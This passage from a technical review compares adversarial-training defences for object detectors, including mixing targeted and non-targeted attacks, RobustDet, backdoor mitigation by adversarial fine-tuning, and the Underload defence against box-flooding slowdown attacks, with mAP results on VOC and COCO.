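Training on one attack gave only partial protection against the other. The detector trained on EBAD at budget 50 scored 66.0 mAP against that attack but 49.4 against OSFD. The one trained on OSFD scored 69.1 against OSFD but 53.5 against EBAD at budget 50. Winter and colleagues say that OSFD training keeps mAP above 65 against EBAD, which is true at budgets of 10 and 30 but not at 50.

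Training on a mix of the two attacks worked better than averaging the single-attack results would suggest. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised mAP against EBAD from 53.5 to 64.8, closing 90% of the gap to training on EBAD alone. It lowered clean mAP by 0.5 and mAP against OSFD by 0.2. The opposite mix, with a quarter OSFD images and the rest EBAD, closed about 80% of the corresponding gap against OSFD.

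Two further scores help explain why the attacks complement each other. One is average precision with all classes merged into one, so it measures whether the detector finds objects but not whether it names them correctly. The other is the share of labelled objects that the detector both finds and names correctly. The table shows how many points each detector lost, compared with its own score on clean images, under the attack it had not trained on:

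| Trained on | Attacked with | Finding objects | Finding and naming them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSFD | EBAD, budget 50 | −11.1 | −19.5 |
| EBAD, budget 50 | OSFD | −17.0 | −13.5 |

OSFD training left YOLOv3 weaker at naming objects, while EBAD training left it weaker at finding them. Winter and colleagues attribute the benefit of mixing the two to the attacks' different effects on the detector's output. Whether an attack is targeted may matter less, but the experiments did not test this separately. EBAD and OSFD differ both in their effects and in whether they are targeted, and no run combined two targeted attacks with different effects, such as one that relabels objects and one that hides them.

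They also mixed OSFD with CAA (Context-Aware Transfer Attack), a second targeted attack, which chooses false classes that fit the other objects in the scene. When a quarter of the images came from CAA, mAP against EBAD at budget 50 rose only to 58.4. Adding a targeted attack to a non-targeted one therefore doesn't always help much.

### How much of the difference is attack strength?

EBAD at budget 50 distorts images far more visibly than OSFD. Its average score on LPIPS, the measure of visible distortion, is 0.62, compared with 0.19 for OSFD. EBAD at budget 10 is closer to OSFD, with an average of 0.11.

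With this weaker version, training on the targeted attack reduced clean accuracy less than training on the non-targeted one, as it did for the EfficientDets. It lowered YOLOv3's clean mAP by only 0.4, while training on OSFD lowered it by 2.3. Raising EBAD's budget to 50 lowered clean mAP by another 6.7, so training on a strong targeted attack can harm clean accuracy much more than training on a weaker non-targeted one. This supports the view that an attack's strength matters more than whether it has a target class, but the evidence comes from a single detector size.

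Training on OSFD images also protected the detector against the weaker EBAD images better than training on those EBAD images did (73.6 mAP against 70.1). The detector trained on the weaker EBAD images scored only 36.9 mAP against OSFD. OSFD, the non-targeted attack, was therefore the better single choice for defence at this strength, though it was also somewhat stronger as measured by LPIPS.

The results for Faster R-CNN were similar to those for YOLOv3 under attack but not on clean images. Training on EBAD at budget 50 gave 74.9 mAP on clean images, 64.5 against EBAD and 33.7 against OSFD. Training on OSFD gave 74.5, 51.5 and 67.4 on the same tests. Clean accuracy was 0.4 points higher after training on the targeted attack than after training on OSFD, whereas for YOLOv3 it was 4.8 points lower. The effect of training on an attack on clean accuracy can evidently depend on the detector's design,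 which complicates any rule based on size. Winter and colleagues trained only one size of each design.

The high scores under attack call for some caution, because Winter and colleagues appear to have tested the retrained detectors on images made against the original ones. One sign of this is that fine-tuning on clean VOC images raised YOLOv3's mAP against EBAD at budget 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. They attribute the gain to the better match between training and test photographs, but it could also arise because the perturbations no longer fit the detector's changed parameters. The same fine-tuning barely helped against OSFD, which transfers well between detectors.

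If the test images were fixed, the scores measure robustness to an attacker who doesn't know that the detector has changed. An attacker who recomputed the perturbations against the retrained YOLOv3 would probably do more damage. Zhang and Wang's best detector kept about 61% of its clean mAP under an attack on its classification loss, while YOLOv3 kept 94% against OSFD after training on it.

### Can a detector resist attacks and stay accurate?

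Winter and colleagues found that mixing in clean images, as Det-AdvProp does, weakened the defence much more than it improved accuracy on clean images. When only a quarter of the training images came from CAA, YOLOv3 scored 23.0 against OSFD, compared with 53.0 when all of them did. Clean mAP improved by 2 points. They recommend using only adversarial images, but they didn't test separate batch norms.

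In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) gave an adversarially trained SSD a few more training steps on attacked images, and its loss went up on most clean images. Training steps on clean images also raised the loss on attacked ones, but by less. This conflict between clean and attacked images was worse for classification than for localization.

Their detector, RobustDet, uses different parameters for different images. A small network called a discriminator first examines the image and produces a set of weights $\pi_i$ that add up to 1. Each adapted convolution layer then combines several sets of parameters according to those weights:

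$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i \theta_i$$

Training encourages the discriminator to give similar weights to all clean images and clearly different weights to attacked ones. This resembles AdvProp's auxiliary batch norm, but RobustDet keeps both behaviours after training and chooses between them for each new image. An attacker can therefore try to fool the discriminator as well. mAP under an attack on the classification loss fell from 41.5 to 37.3 without the part of the training loss that separates clean from attacked images.

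Dong and colleagues trained with a non-targeted 20-step attack at a budget of 8. One version of RobustDet also learns to reconstruct the clean image from its internal features. On VOC, with an IoU threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| Detector | Clean | Attack on classification loss | Attack on localization loss | DAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSD, ordinary training | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
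| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 52.0 |
| RobustDet with reconstruction | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 56.6 |

RobustDet lost only 2.1 mAP on clean images, and its non-targeted training also worked well against DAG's targeted loss. On COCO, clean mAP fell further, from 42.0 to 36.7, but mAP under the classification attack rose from 0.4 to 20.6.

Dong and colleagues compare this with a loss of nearly 30 points for Zhang and Wang's method, which overstates the difference. They measure that loss from a baseline of 77.5, but Zhang and Wang's detector had a lower baseline and lost 24 points from it. Zhang and Wang trained their detector from scratch, while RobustDet started from a model already trained on clean images.

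RobustDet comes in one size, so its results can't show whether small detectors need weaker attacks when trained for defence. They do suggest that adversarial training loses some accuracy because clean and attacked images share the same parameters. If so, a small detector that does badly when trained on non-targeted examples might improve more with a few extra parameters for those examples than with weaker examples.

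Another approach keeps the detector's design but changes its backbone. Winter and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Li, Chen and Hu in which starting from a backbone pretrained on adversarial images made a detector much more resistant to attack. Chen and colleagues had found that this kind of pretraining made little difference on clean or corrupted images after long training on COCO. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of robustness, and the backbones may have been trained against attacks of different strength. The 2025 study also found that RobustDet's discriminator works mainly against strong perturbations, so the discriminator might add little at a budget of 1.

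### Training against attackers with a specific aim

Real attackers usually want a particular result, not just a higher loss. This matters for backdoors, which Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) study in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by tampering with a detector's training. The detector works normally until an object carries a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and then misclassifies or misses the object.

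The defender in their study has the compromised detector and a few hundred clean images, but doesn't know the trigger or which error it causes. The defender uses adversarial examples in place of the trigger and fine-tunes the detector to classify the altered object correctly.

Dunnett and colleagues argue that raising the classification loss is only an indirect way to produce either error. A false detection needs a wrong class to score above the confidence cut-off $\tau$, and a disappearance needs every class to score below it. A higher loss doesn't guarantee either result. They therefore define one loss for each and lower them:

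$$L_{mis} = \mathrm{softplus}(\tau - s_{wrong}), \qquad L_{dis} = \mathrm{softplus}(s_{max} - \tau)$$

Here $s_{wrong}$ is the highest score of any wrong class, $s_{max}$ is the highest score of any class, and $\mathrm{softplus}(t) = \log(1+e^t)$. An extra term in the misclassification branch favours one dominant wrong class over several weak ones. The attack combines the two branches, giving more weight to the one closer to succeeding.

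Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and the detector gives an object 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for its most likely wrong class. The dog score has to fall by 0.2 for the object to disappear, while the wrong class has to gain 0.3 for the object to be misclassified. The losses are 0.80 for disappearance and 0.85 for misclassification, so disappearance gets about 51% of the weight. Because scores stay between 0 and 1, neither aim can get more than about 62% with this cut-off, so both always influence the attack to some extent.

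This counts as targeted in the broad sense, since it aims for a kind of error, but the attacker never chooses a class. Dunnett and colleagues compared it with raising the classification loss on the same object, using the detectors DINO, FCOS and YOLOv5m6. On VOC, the median success rate of the backdoor was about 36% lower with the goal-specific attack. On a dataset of traffic signs, the two attacks worked about equally well overall, but raising the loss worked better against backdoors that make signs disappear. Matching the attack to the attacker's aim can therefore help, but not consistently.

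The best version reduced the backdoor's median success rate to 16.3% on VOC, compared with 94.5% for the best method borrowed from classifiers. Most of the adversarial attack's effect depended on an additional training loss used after it, which applies only to predictions for the altered object. This loss reduced the success rate by 67% on VOC. Without it, the many background predictions dilute the correction.

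That focus on one object is almost the opposite of what worked in Det-AdvProp, where false labels on object anchors alone did not improve ordinary accuracy. The best labels for an attack can evidently depend on whether the goal is to repair a known type of error or to improve a detector in general.

### Floods of false boxes

Some attackers try to slow a detector down by making it produce thousands of false boxes. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes in pairs, so once there are enough boxes, doubling their number roughly quadruples its running time. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a defence against these attacks called Underload.

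They train on images that raise the objectness loss, because perturbations that do this affect the detector much as the slowing attacks do. The outputs from the two had a similarity of around 0.9, where 1 means identical direction, compared with 0 to 0.2 for perturbations that raise the classification loss. Targeted and non-targeted attacks are nearly the same for objectness, so this defence can't show which is better to train on.

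Choi and Tian had earlier added objectness to adversarial training for YOLOv4. They made three altered copies of each image, one for each part of the loss, and trained on the most damaging copy together with the clean image. This raised mAP under objectness attacks by up to 21 points on KITTI, a driving dataset. Underload instead leaves most of each object unaltered and perturbs the background, where Wang and colleagues found that false objects appear more easily.

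They trained with four-step PGD and a budget of 1. The table compares Underload with Zhang and Wang's method on VOC. All figures are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The Overload attack raises the confidence of as many boxes as possible.

| Detector | Training | Clean | Under Overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3t | Ordinary | 55.8 | 5.2 |
| YOLOv3t | Zhang and Wang | 38.3 | 29.9 |
| YOLOv3t | Underload | 48.5 | 33.3 |
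| YOLOv5s | Ordinary | 73.3 | 4.5 |
| YOLOv5s | Zhang and Wang | 57.7 | 49.4 |
| YOLOv5s | Underload | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| YOLOv8s | Ordinary | 82.5 | 7.7 |
| YOLOv8s | Zhang and Wang | 68.8 | 53.0 |
| YOLOv8s | Underload | 72.6 | 66.5 |

Underload kept more clean accuracy and gave better protection on all three detectors. However, with a budget of 1, Zhang and Wang's method lowered the clean scores of these detectors on COCO by 11 to 14 points, compared with about 2 points for D1 and D3. The YOLO scores use a looser IoU threshold and the attack took more steps, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that a budget suited to one detector family may be too strong for another.

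Wang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks that tried to fill the background with objects of a chosen class. The attacks produced more false cars than false boats on a racing track, and the reverse on a beach. On a plain black image, the two classes were equally easy to produce. Det-AdvProp's targeted version assigns random classes to background anchors, and many of these don't suit the scene. This may partly explain why its targeted examples are weaker than its non-targeted ones. Choosing plausible classes might strengthen the targeted examples without a larger budget.

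### Do later studies vary detector size?

None of these defence studies trained several sizes of one detector with both targeted and non-targeted attacks. Winter and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Choi and Tian used one size of each design. Wang and colleagues used small models from three generations of YOLO, which differ in much more than size. Dunnett and colleagues repaired three detectors of different designs. These studies therefore neither confirm nor contradict the switch between D2 and D3.

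*Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) offers some indirect evidence. The method altered only a fraction of the training images and used each gradient twice, once to change the image and once to update the network. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 76.5% with no more computation than ordinary training. Full AdvProp with a one-step attack reached 77.5%, but took three times as much computation.

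Using the same gradient for both the attack and training requires a non-targeted attack, because the network has to learn from the correct labels, while a targeted attack needs the gradient for false ones. Someone training a small detector therefore can't combine this method, which saves computation, with targeted attacks, which worked better for D0, D1 and D2. Mei and colleagues report that Fast AdvProp scales better with larger models and can be adapted to object detection. The better scaling fits the pattern for non-targeted examples, but Fast AdvProp has no targeted version for comparison.

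Mei and colleagues describe this as a switch from targeted to non-targeted attacks, which implies that the AdvProp they started from was targeted, but the published AdvProp objective is non-targeted. If the original EfficientNet classifiers were trained on targeted examples, B0's accuracy gain from AdvProp would match D0's gain from targeted examples, and D0's loss with non-targeted examples would be less puzzling.

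They also ran into label leaking, in which a network infers the correct label from the perturbation. Their first attempts to reuse gradients failed because batch normalisation passed information between images in the same batch, and they fixed this by shuffling the images. Det-AdvProp doesn't reuse gradients, so it may not have this problem, but the failure shows that the usefulness of a non-targeted attack can depend on how the trainer computes it.

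The size comparison is also harder to repeat on transformer detectors. Many of them, including those with Swin backbones, use layer normalisation, which calculates its statistics separately for each image, so there are no shared batch statistics for an auxiliary batch norm to separate. A trainer could still give clean and adversarial images separate learned scales and shifts, which accounted for nearly all of the improvement on clean images in the ResNet-18 experiments. RobustDet's SSD also lacks batch normalisation, and it still benefited from separate parameters.
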